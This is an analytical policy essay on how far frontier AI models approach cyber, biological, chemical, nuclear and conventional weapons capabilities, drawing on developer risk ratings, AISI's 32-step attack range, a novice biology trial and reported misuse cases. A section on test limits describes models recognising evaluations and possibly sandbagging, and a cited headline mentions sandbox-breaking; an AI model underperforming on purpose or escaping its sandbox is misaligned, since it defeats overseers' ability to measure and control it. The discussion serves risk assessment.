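In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's finding that both are Critical for cyber and High for biological and chemical weapons. By OpenAI's definitions, the High rating means that the models could help a novice with known agents, but that the company does not think they could help an expert create a highly dangerous new one.

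Anthropic reached a similar result by its own method. In September it placed Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1 but not CB-2, and in November it decided that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) records that the company assessed the model against its critical capability levels for all the fields it covers. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, notes that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds.

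### Why these ratings are not legal or military findings

A Critical rating is a company's judgement about its own product under rules the company wrote. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders may reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. The rating commits OpenAI to certain precautions, but it does not make the model a weapon under any treaty, because the law on biological and chemical weapons depends on what the owner intends to do. It also doesn't show whether the model would work in a war.

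The companies also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons among its recent changes. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the same month that OpenAI was revising its framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ratings given under different versions of a framework may therefore not be comparable.

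Developers often add safeguards because they cannot rule out a dangerous capability, even when they have not shown that the model has it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests had not ruled out that the models could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. That is a sensible way for a company to decide how to protect its product, but an intelligence analyst who treated the same rating as proof that anyone with the model could make such a weapon would be overstating the evidence.

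The thresholds are also vague. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision about CB-2 but complains that the company has not explained what result would have triggered the threshold. He describes Anthropic as gathering a lot of data, seeing that the new model scores somewhat higher than the last one, and making an overall judgement. If each model is only a little better than the one before, it is hard to say which release crosses the threshold.

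### The 32-step network attack

Independent tests can show whether the ratings correspond to anything an attacker could use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test AI models. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence, from looking around the network to taking it over completely. AISI's estimates of the time a human expert would need range from 14 to 20 hours. Earlier tests mostly used short, separate puzzles, and a model could solve many of those without being able to carry out a sequence of linked steps.

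*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), by AISI researchers, reports the first results. With the same limit on how much text they could process, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single attempt reached step 22. Two months later, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and by May a newer version had done so in 6 of 10.

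A model must be very reliable to finish a long chain of steps. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, a model would need to succeed at about 96 per cent of steps to finish a 32-step chain in 3 attempts out of 10, and at about 98 per cent to finish in 6 out of 10. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a model can often retry one that fails, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability can double the rate of completed attacks. It also shows why a model may seem harmless on such a test until shortly before it can finish.

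The range was easier than most real targets in that no defenders watched the network and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires success against hardened targets, so success on the range alone cannot show that a model has reached it.

Evidence from real software makes up for some of this. On 5 November OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it also rates Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Skilled people have searched both programs for flaws for decades. The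 counts are OpenAI's, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the severity of the Firefox flaws and has begun releasing fixes.

### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on biology points to a smaller effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial, run between June and August 2025, in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Some could use the leading AI models of the time, and the others had only the internet.

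Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core series, against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that means almost nothing. The group with AI did better in four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance, to 2.62.

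Because only nine people finished, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. Modest help at each task could produce such a doubling. A novice with a 60 per cent chance at each of five tasks would complete all five about 8 per cent of the time. If AI raised each chance to 70 per cent, she would complete all five about 17 per cent of the time. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they made no difference.

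The trial also doesn't show what newer models can do. The models that OpenAI and Anthropic rated in autumn 2026 are more than a year newer than those in the trial, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with them. On the other hand, the participants had a working laboratory and supplies, while an armed group would have to obtain both without attracting attention and then find a way to use what it made.

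### Why tests can overstate or understate ability

Written tests before the trial had suggested a larger effect. On the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025), expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on difficult practical questions from their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored almost 44 per cent. The trial did not find that novices with a chatbot outperformed trained scientists, although a reader might have expected that from these scores.

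The test questions came with the relevant facts already selected. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which of twenty details matters, so she may ask the model the wrong question and get a correct answer that doesn't help. She may also misread a correct instruction or lack the hand skills to follow it, and if she ruins a sample she may lose days. An AI model attacking a computer network carries out each step itself, gets the result at once and can try again in seconds. This probably explains much of why AI has advanced further towards a usable capability in cyber than in biology.

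Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is, because testers may do elicitation (getting a model to perform at its best) badly or stop too early. When the AISI researchers let models process 100 million tokens instead of 10 million on their network ranges, performance rose by up to 59 per cent. An attacker with enough money could do the same without special skill. An attacker with a copy of the model could go further by training it on specialist data and removing its tendency to refuse.

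Testers may also miss dangerous capabilities because, as Bengio and colleagues found, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 suspected it was being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model except Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards. A model that recognises a test could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If OpenAI's testers suspect sandbagging, the company's framework lets them use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability instead of its score.

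GPT-6.2 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model is less capable or is holding back on a test. It was OpenAI's newest and strongest release, but its scores on the easier biological tests fell slightly. It may have been a little worse at those tasks. But GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, and thezvi was unsure whether it had held back.

Anthropic's exercise with expert teams avoids some weaknesses of written tests. Teams had 16 hours to produce a research plan with help from Mythos 5.2. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another concerned rare earths. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Yet no plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model often cited irrelevant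 literature and mistook minor variations for new ideas.

The model saved experts about two and a half weeks of reading and analysis but did not give them a plan likely to work. This result comes closest of those published to measuring conversion time, but it covers only the planning stage, where AI helps most.

### Where each kind of weapon stands

General AI has crossed a weapons-relevant threshold in cyber. The AISI range and the Firefox and Linux results are consistent with OpenAI's rating, and finding a flaw in widely used software helps an attacker more directly than a good exam answer about viruses does. Criminals and smaller states have the most to gain, because they lack the skilled staff that major powers already employ in their cyber commands. Major powers mainly gain scale, though they may gain new capabilities too. In December 2026, the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic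 Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported that US officials said both companies had developed software able to break certain encryption standards. The technical details are not yet clear. thezvi's *AI #197* reports that eight technology firms and the US government responded by urging a rapid move to new forms of encryption.

For biological weapons, the relevant level of capability depends on who is using the model. Developers now treat their best models as able to help novices with known agents. This is a reasonable precaution, but no published experiment has shown that a novice with a 2026 model can do the laboratory work. Experts save time on planning. A state programme would probably gain less than novices or experts, at least until a model can contribute ideas that the programme's scientists would not have had. Anthropic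 has reported blocking scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, which is some sign of demand.

Much less is known about chemical weapons. OpenAI groups them with biological weapons and uses its biological tests as the indicator for both, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. A High rating for "biological and chemical" capability is therefore little evidence of chemical capability. The two could well differ, since a chemical attacker must make and handle a substance in quantity, and a model's advice does not replace the production plant needed to do that.

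Public evidence on nuclear weapons is thinner still. In 2023 OpenAI tracked nuclear and radiological threats together with chemical and biological ones. In its 2025 framework it moved them to its research categories, which cover dangers that it does not yet think meet its criteria for tracking. Google DeepMind still includes them in its thresholds. Proper testing would require secret weapons data, which is partly why OpenAI plans to consult the US government. The lack of evidence is less worrying here than in biology, because a model cannot supply plutonium or enriched uranium. But help with design and simulation might shorten the conversion time for a state that already has the material. The nuclear capability is the only one in OpenAI's framework defined partly by secrecy, since its description includes speeding up the development of a weapon "while remaining undetected".

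None of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind has a threshold for conventional weapons. OpenAI tracks a danger only if, among other things, it was not possible with older tools and its harm is immediate or irreversible. Few improvements in artillery or logistics would qualify. But a model that sorts drone footage or plans ammunition deliveries materially helps an army use its weapons. In July 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which suggests that it expected such help. If so, general AI may have become relevant to conventional weapons before any other kind, and no developer's rating would have shown it.

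## How far can civilian AI development take an actor towards a weapon?

To make a militarily useful AI model part of a weapon, an actor usually has to train it further on specialised data, connect it to equipment, test the result physically and teach an organisation to use it. Civilian companies do all of these things for ordinary reasons, so an actor can get some way towards a weapon without intending to. How far the actor gets depends largely on how much of the weapon is software.

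### Five stages between a model and a weapon

The table shows the steps from a general model to an armed force that can use the weapon. "Doctrine" means a force's agreed way of fighting.

| Stage | Ordinary civilian reason | What remains to be done for a weapon | Outside trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | Selling help with programming, research and office work | Everything specific to the weapon and its targets | Chips, data centres and published test scores |
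| Specialised data and tuning | Making the model reliable at one job, such as tracking fishing boats | Equipment that can act on the model's output | The dataset, if it leaks, and the people who label it |
| Integration with equipment | Flying crop-survey drones or running laboratory robots | A warhead or agent, and proof that the system works outside the workshop | Purchases of parts and joint projects with arms makers |
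| Physical testing | Certifying that a product is safe | Production in quantity and trained users | Launches, test ranges and accidents |
| Organisation and doctrine | Training staff and writing procedures | An order to use the weapon | Budgets, contracts, exercises and manuals |

An actor can start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published for anyone to download and run. This avoids the cost of building a general model and most of the traces that building one would leave, so an outsider who watches only data centres would not see it. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, warn that open-weight releases could change how countries compete over military AI.

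### A dataset of warships

Since capable models are easy to get, good data often matters more. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* that universities, companies and armed forces mostly use the same published methods, and differ increasingly in their data and in how they collect and check it. For example, in August 2023, researchers in their laboratory at Berkeley found a dataset called Zhousidun on a public website for sharing training images. The name is the Chinese nickname for Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system. The dataset contained 608 pictures of warships, mostly American destroyers, from public sources such as news outlets and Google Earth, with boxes drawn around the ships' radars and missile launchers.

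Ship detection has good civilian uses, such as catching illegal fishing and ships that evade sanctions. But researchers normally draw a box around the whole ship, and a coastguard has little reason to locate the radar on a destroyer.

Gupta and colleagues tested the pictures by using them to train a common open-source detector on ten graphics chips of a type that Nvidia launched in 2016. On 51 pictures held back from training, the detector scored 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On computer-generated pictures of a destroyer at sea, it scored 0.45. There it found only 26 per cent of the radars and launchers, although 87 per cent of its detections were correct. In views from steep angles above the ship, like those from a satellite, it found 18 per cent.

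They concluded that no military was likely to field such a model. They also thought a small set of real pictures, combined with modern training methods, could turn it into a powerful detector. Press photographs are easy to collect online, but flying a drone close to an American destroyer is much harder, and a navy is better placed to do it than a student.

Nobody has established who made the dataset or why. The account's name pointed to ShanghaiTech University, but Gupta and colleagues could not tell whether the account belonged to an academic, a navy computer scientist or an undergraduate hoping to impress defence employers. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) later states as fact that the dataset was meant to train a model to identify and target parts of warships. The labels make that plausible, but the original investigation did not show it.

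### Cheap models on Ukrainian drones

Ukraine's experience indicates how quickly a country at war can turn civilian AI to military use. Ukrainian developers trained publicly available models on classified battlefield data, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025). The article summarises *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, for which CSIS, a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers.

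Respeecher, one of the companies in the CSIS study, made artificial voices for Hollywood before the war. Its software now helps a network of microphones recognise drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model on it, and engineers then update the listening stations remotely.

Companies that make onboard drone software mostly train small models for single tasks, because a small, cheap chip can run them in flight. Gupta and Reddie describe these models as about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. The boards that run them have about a fourteenth of the power of Nvidia's H200, a high-end data-centre chip. Models of this size fall far below the compute thresholds governments have set.

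A finished module, containing a chip, software and sometimes a camera, is often smaller than a bar of soap and fits many kinds of drone. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, quotes a price as low as $25 for adding AI targeting to a drone and reports that such systems succeed only if developers test and train them with real users in combat.

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Manufacturers and officials have reasons to be optimistic about their own systems, so the exact figures warrant some caution, but even half that gain would matter to an army.

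AI was a cheap addition to drones that Ukraine was already mass-producing. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, and that year its forces began buying 10,000 with AI, equal to about 0.5 per cent of that total. It also had daily footage from the front and soldiers who could report faults. A country at peace could copy the software and still lack the mass production, the footage and the soldiers' reports.

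The last stage, organisation, also went unusually fast. Soldiers can learn to operate a drone with autonomous features in half an hour to a day, and the defence ministry has made it easier to buy AI modules separately. CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* credits private companies and start-ups, many of them small teams, with much of the innovation. In peacetime, projects often fail at this stage. Gupta and colleagues observe that Germany's leading AI research institutions rarely pass their work to the German armed forces, and that even the leading militaries struggle to turn research into equipment.

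Most of these Ukrainian systems, like the detector trained on Zhousidun, are models built for one job. They are good evidence about civilian computer vision but weaker evidence about general-purpose AI.

### Why testing takes a growing share of the time

Suppose a state has a good civilian model and a drone industry, and its leaders decide to build a guided weapon. Its engineers need two months to tune the model, six to integrate it with the equipment and four to test the result. They have to finish each step before starting the next, so the conversion time is twelve months.

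Now suppose AI coding tools halve the time for tuning and integration. Tuning takes one month, integration three and testing still four, so the total falls to eight months. Testing's share of the total rises from a third to a half. Even if AI reduced tuning and integration to nothing, the state would still need four months for testing.

A failed test could cancel the gain. If the engineers had to spend another month on the software and then repeat the four months of testing, they would need thirteen months, more than in the original plan. Without AI, the same failure would have delayed them even more. In real projects, teams can work on several steps at once and replace some physical tests with simulation, but AI still saves less time overall if it speeds up only the software.

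A real group got as far as a test firing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes a cell in northern Yemen that was working on three weapons:

- a guided rocket
- a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 kilometres
- a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres at more than five times the speed of sound

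The cell used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance and control software. Its members ran several copies at once and gave them different jobs, such as doing research, writing code and reviewing it.

The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours, they asked Claude to help work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts, but the cell had already built simulation tools that run without Claude.

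The Yemen case is good evidence that an armed group can use a commercial model for serious weapons engineering. It is weaker evidence of how much the model helped, because Anthropic had only a limited view of the programme and the members already had hardware and expertise. AI could answer their questions about the failure within minutes, but they would have had to build and fire another rocket to test the answers. The cell was building weapons from the start and used a civilian tool to do so, rather than drifting towards a weapon through civilian work.

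Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested this kind of engineering directly by asking models to write software that steers a simulated drone into a vehicle. The software from Claude Opus 5, the best model on this task, hit a parked, brightly coloured car in 80 per cent of launches, but the rate fell to 8 per cent when the vehicle's colour blended into the background. No model's software could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. Across all settings, Opus 5's software hit the vehicle in 20 per cent of launches, compared with 1.6 per cent for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

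Anthropic regards these results as a lower bound because the models had no internet access and no human partner to correct their mistakes. This reasoning is fair, but the simulated images were simpler than real ones, which made parts of the task easier. The researchers write that nothing substitutes for hardware tests when a system has to work on a battlefield.

### Where software is most of the weapon, and where it is not

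An actor needs very little besides a model to gain a usable cyberattack capability. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. The group used the model to carry out attacks as well as for advice. The September 2026 report also describes a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, and criminals who went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

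Integration and testing took ten of the twelve months in the invented example, but they may take a hacker hours, because a hacker needs no factory and can try a technique on the real target. Organisation still matters. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and found that dangerous users now differ from the rest in how they orchestrate the work rather than in technical skill.

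Most of these operations stole data. Breaking a machine is harder than stealing data, because the attacker has to know how that machine behaves. The makers of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, reportedly tested it on real centrifuges first.

A missile needs an engine, an airframe, explosives and somewhere to fire it. Anthropic expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now. Buying materials leaves evidence, though it can be hard to spot. In one of the September cases, a man who called himself a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for goods for Russian government and defence customers. One order was for magnetic sensors that he said were for biomedical work. Anthropic notes that each of his requests seemed mundane on its own.

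A state with a modern life-science industry already has laboratories, trained staff and often collections of dangerous microbes, so it needs to acquire less to make a biological weapon than a state without an enrichment plant needs to make a nuclear one. AI can also speed up the paperwork. In one case in the September report, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a user's complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The research would still have required a high-containment laboratory and live viruses.

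A single biology project can also be both civilian and military. Another application in the report proposed making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. It presented this as civilian research, but the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

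Chemical weapons need production on a larger scale. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had money, trained chemists and its own plant, and still produced impure sarin for its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed more than a dozen people.

For nuclear weapons, obtaining fissile material can matter more than testing. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design, but it had first built enormous plants to enrich the uranium.

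### Finding targets for weapons that already exist

A state with an air force may need AI only to find targets, in which case it already has the weapon, the test range and the trained crews. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the debate about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons has distracted policymakers from this more immediate use of commercial models.

Khlaaf and colleagues point out that developers train commercial models on huge amounts of personal information, some scraped from the web and some bought from data brokers. Attackers can recover parts of that data by questioning a model, and no known method reliably prevents this. They argue that a civilian model can therefore link information people gave to shops and social networks with an army's list of targets. They want developers to keep personal data out of commercial models, and they suggest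 that armed forces may have to keep their own AI separate from those models.

Khlaaf and colleagues' main examples of harm are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that the Israeli military has used to select targets in Gaza. They acknowledge that none of these is a foundation model. For commercial models, they rely largely on proposals and sales pitches, such as the suggestion that an OpenAI image generator could help Pentagon computers to recognise targets. In 2024, they therefore had better evidence that AI targeting could kill civilians than that general-purpose models were killing them.

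Later tests support their worry about capability. In Anthropic's evaluation, the best model located photographs with a median error of 37 kilometres, compared with 151 kilometres for top players of a similar online game, who worked with different pictures. The best model at estimating where Twitter users lived from a week of their posts had a median error of about 20 kilometres. At least one model reliably placed 8 per cent of the users within a kilometre of their assessed homes, usually because the users had mentioned a street, a campus building or a named venue.

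The same tests raise doubts about the proposed remedy. The Twitter posts had been public since 2010, so the researchers checked whether the models had memorised the users. They found no sign of it, and the models worked out the locations from clues in the posts. The check covered only one dataset, so it does not prove that models hold no personal data. But if a model can infer where someone lives from new posts, removing old posts from its training data will do little to protect them.

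Khlaaf and colleagues also argue that commercial models are too inaccurate and insecure for military use, and they cite a US Navy official who advised against using them in operations. This is compatible with their fear that armies will use the models anyway, because a force that tolerates mistakes can still use an unreliable targeting system, which harms the people it wrongly identifies.

One of the Chinese cases in the September report shows how little may separate a simulation from a targeting tool. An actor built about 16 software modules that ranked an opponent's radars and missile sites by value and vulnerability. Partway through, the actor changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic could see the change because the work ran on its service. The actor was also running another model on an internal network, where no outside company would have seen such a change.

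### Has any state got there through civilian AI alone?

None of the cases reviewed here shows a state reaching a weapons threshold through civilian AI alone. Ukraine was openly arming itself and used AI to improve drones it was already building. The Yemeni cell was not a state. Anthropic judged that the Chinese user who built the radar-ranking software was a defence researcher with links to a military academy. Nobody knows who made Zhousidun, and the model trained on it was too weak to field.

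Civilian AI development takes an actor furthest towards a weapon in cyber, where some civilian models already give attackers material help. But the state-linked groups that Anthropic caught using Claude for espionage had already decided what they wanted to do and chosen their targets.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that no state has built up a weapons-relevant AI capability through ordinary civilian work while still undecided about building a weapon. Investigators notice a project when somebody fires a rocket, labels a destroyer's radar or enters the coordinates of an air base. A state doing only civilian work would leave no such signs.

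### Commerce, insurance and hedging

Actors build AI capability for at least three reasons, and the military result may be similar whichever one applies. The most common reason is commerce, and a company may never think about weapons. Small and medium-sized firms told Boulanin and colleagues that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority. The same people may also do both civilian and military work. Anthropic traced nine accounts to a small Russian team that was building software for a swarm of attack drones, and the team used eight of them only for ordinary freelance jobs.

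A government may also want to protect itself against losing access to foreign AI. European countries depend heavily on American AI, and Ward-Jackson and McBride cite an estimate that a fully independent European technology industry would take $300 billion and ten years to build. They propose a cheaper option, "AI latency", in which Europe would keep buying foreign models but be ready to replace them.

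Ward-Jackson and McBride propose that a group of willing countries start without waiting for the rest of Europe. Each would need a national laboratory or a strong AI company, such as France's Mistral. Engineers would practise adapting open-weight models and distilling large models, which means training smaller ones to imitate them. Government departments would learn to switch suppliers routinely. The members would also agree in advance what counts as a crisis, such as a sudden export ban or a loss of access that affects critical services. Ward-Jackson and McBride warn that without such an agreement, Europe would be unable to act when it needed a replacement quickly.

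A state might also be hedging, though none of the cases reviewed here documents one doing so with civilian AI. Hedging differs in principle from the insurance in the European proposal, which would provide a replacement model if a supplier were lost. A hedging state would build a weapon if a military threat emerged.

A rival government might not trust the distinction. Ward-Jackson and McBride borrow their idea from Japan's nuclear latency, call AI fundamental to future military power, and promise deterrence as well as resilience. Officials in Moscow or Beijing could read that as a description of hedging.

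The stages of build-up offer some help in distinguishing a government that fears only the loss of its supplier from one that is hedging. The first would pay for models, data and engineers, but would have no reason to pay for fitting the models to missiles or testing the result. The second might pay for some of that work too. But most governments already have armed forces that routinely integrate and test weapons, so an outsider would also need to know which models those forces were using, and on whose orders.

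## Can outsiders tell civilian AI from military AI and infer intent?

Officials can't rely on what another government says its AI is for, so they have to judge from what they can see. This is much easier with some technologies than with others. A photograph is enough to tell a battleship from a cargo ship, but a data centre looks the same whether its computers are used to plan deliveries or air strikes.

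### Why some technologies are easier to judge

Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference with two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It is high when the military and civilian versions look different, are developed or deployed differently, or take a long time to convert from one to the other. Integration is how widely and deeply armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It tends to be high when the technology has many uses and is cheap to adopt.

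When a technology has low distinguishability, outsiders have to look more closely, perhaps by sending inspectors into factories, but a government has more to lose by letting them in if the technology is also highly integrated. An inspector who checks a commercial drone factory for hidden armed drones might also learn how the country makes its other military drones, or copy a power system that a foreign competitor would want. A technology that is both hard to distinguish and widely used falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where a treaty would need inspections too intrusive for any government to accept safely.

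| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range rockets since 1970: treaties with various kinds of verification | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships and combat aircraft: treaties that rely on national intelligence or limited inspections | Cyber weapons, and drones since 2006: proposals but no treaty |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. They counted 29 episodes because some technologies changed over time. Five fell into the dead zone: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. States agreed on limits for only one of the five, biotechnology, through the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the 29 episodes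 strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

Rockets and spacecraft offer evidence on this question because the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over both. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. It wanted to inspect space-launch sites as well as missile bases, since the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for both. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the two were easier to tell apart, because Soviet missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

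Space technology changed in the opposite direction. By the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. Hostility between the two countries does not fully explain the failure, because they signed a missile treaty in June 1979 while the anti-satellite talks were stalled.

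However, five episodes are a small sample, and Vaynman and Volpe coded both the technologies and the outcomes themselves. Their entries for cyber weapons, drones and space list proposals for agreements, but their entry for motor vehicles lists neither agreements nor proposals, which may mean only that nobody wanted a limit. The theory is also about treaties, and a government with good spies may judge a rival correctly without one.

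Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Any sign of military use would probably be hidden in a system's code, and states would refuse to show code that could reveal how their other systems work. They suggested in 2023 that governments might do better to regulate how states use AI than what AI they possess, although a victim could then respond only after the damage was done.

They have since proposed making military AI easier to recognise. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), they call for an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would give their military systems verifiable marks, such as watermarks or distinct hardware. A state building a secret weapon would not mark it, but if most states marked theirs, anyone caught with an unmarked military system would face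 more pressure to explain it.

### Hickey's ratings, two years on

Hickey, then at OpenAI, applied this theory to general-purpose models in 2024. He argues that distinguishability varies over a model's development, so he separately rates the model's inputs, its capabilities, the system built around it and its deployment.

| Factor | How distinguishable, according to Hickey in 2024 | How the rating looks in 2026 |
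|---|---|---|
| Data | Low | Still low for general data, higher for specialised labels |
| Algorithms | Very low | Little changed |
| Computing power | Low to medium | Weaker, because training reveals less about capability |
| Model capabilities | Falling as models become more general and knowledgeable, or harder to assess | Falling as he predicted |
| Hardware | High | Right for missiles, too high for small drones |
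| Software | Medium | Better for the company hosting a model than for a rival state |
| Information environment | Medium | Unsettled, since AI helps both analysts and forgers |
| Specialisation | Rising if military and civilian models diverge | The models may diverge where outsiders can't see it |
| Spillover | Falling if civilian advances improve military capability | Probably falling |

OpenAI offers Terra for reading invoices and also rates its cyberattack capability Critical, so outsiders can infer almost nothing about a customer's intent from its choice of model.

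Hickey expected large training runs to be visible from their power use, water use and heat. They still are, but training compute has become a poorer guide to capability. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same cluster of chips may also serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

Hickey's high rating for hardware fits specialised systems such as the US Navy's Aegis. He recalls that Vladimir Putin supported an American deployment of Aegis in 2009 because it would not be very effective against Russian missiles. Russia could infer something about American aims from the system's limits. That reassurance did not last, and Russia later complained that Aegis launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles. For drones, the rating is hard to reconcile with Vaynman and Volpe's own data, which class military and civilian drones since 2006 as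 hard to distinguish. Ukraine's soap-sized AI modules fit on drones of this kind.

A company that hosts a model can often see what its customers do with it. Anthropic, for example, noticed when a Chinese user changed a simulation's targets to sites in Taiwan. Rival governments cannot see this, and neither can a developer once it has published a model's parameters. In 2024, Hickey said that every company producing frontier models was American and had rules against misuse, which offered some reassurance. Chinese developers now publish capable open-weight models such as Kimi K3, and users can remove the safeguards.

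Deployment depends on what Hickey calls the convertibility cost, which is everything an actor must spend to adapt a civilian capability to military use. A high cost makes civilian and military AI easier to tell apart, as does a long conversion time. Hickey also imagines measuring spillover as a ratio. If a 10 per cent improvement in civilian models produced a 9 per cent improvement in military capability, the ratio would be 0.9, and a rival would have reason to treat every civilian advance as a military one. Nobody has measured this ratio, and it is not clear what unit would suit both percentages, but it helps in thinking about how much a civilian advance should worry a rival.

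Hickey believed the ratio was low in 2024 because military use of these models was "very limited". It has probably risen since. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) reports that the Israeli military used foundation models in Gaza to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, and that the results may have fed into its targeting systems. The Pentagon's contracts with four leading AI companies also suggest that the ratio has risen.

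Military and civilian models could also become less alike. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) predicts that military AI will learn from data that commercial developers can't obtain, and will have to meet requirements that public tests don't cover. By Hickey's reasoning, this should make the two kinds easier to distinguish, but outsiders can't see differences inside a classified network. The same paper notes that SpaceX, which already launches satellites for the US military, has acquired the Grok models. Such a company can use a commercial model for military purposes without signing a contract with another AI developer, so observers lose one possible sign of military use.

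### Is civilian AI inseparable from military AI?

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, goes further than Hickey and lists "dual-use inseparability" among the reasons why AI will be harder to control than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The paper is a consultant's preliminary draft and carries little authority, but the claim follows fairly naturally from the generality of the models. If one model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, perhaps only its users can be classed as civilian or military.

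This is true of a general model on its own. Hickey similarly writes that whether a system is civilian or military depends on who uses it. But most weapons consist of more than a model. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* points out that AI has to be integrated with hardware or infrastructure before it has any military effect. An observer who knows that a model is steering a missile can easily tell that the use is military.

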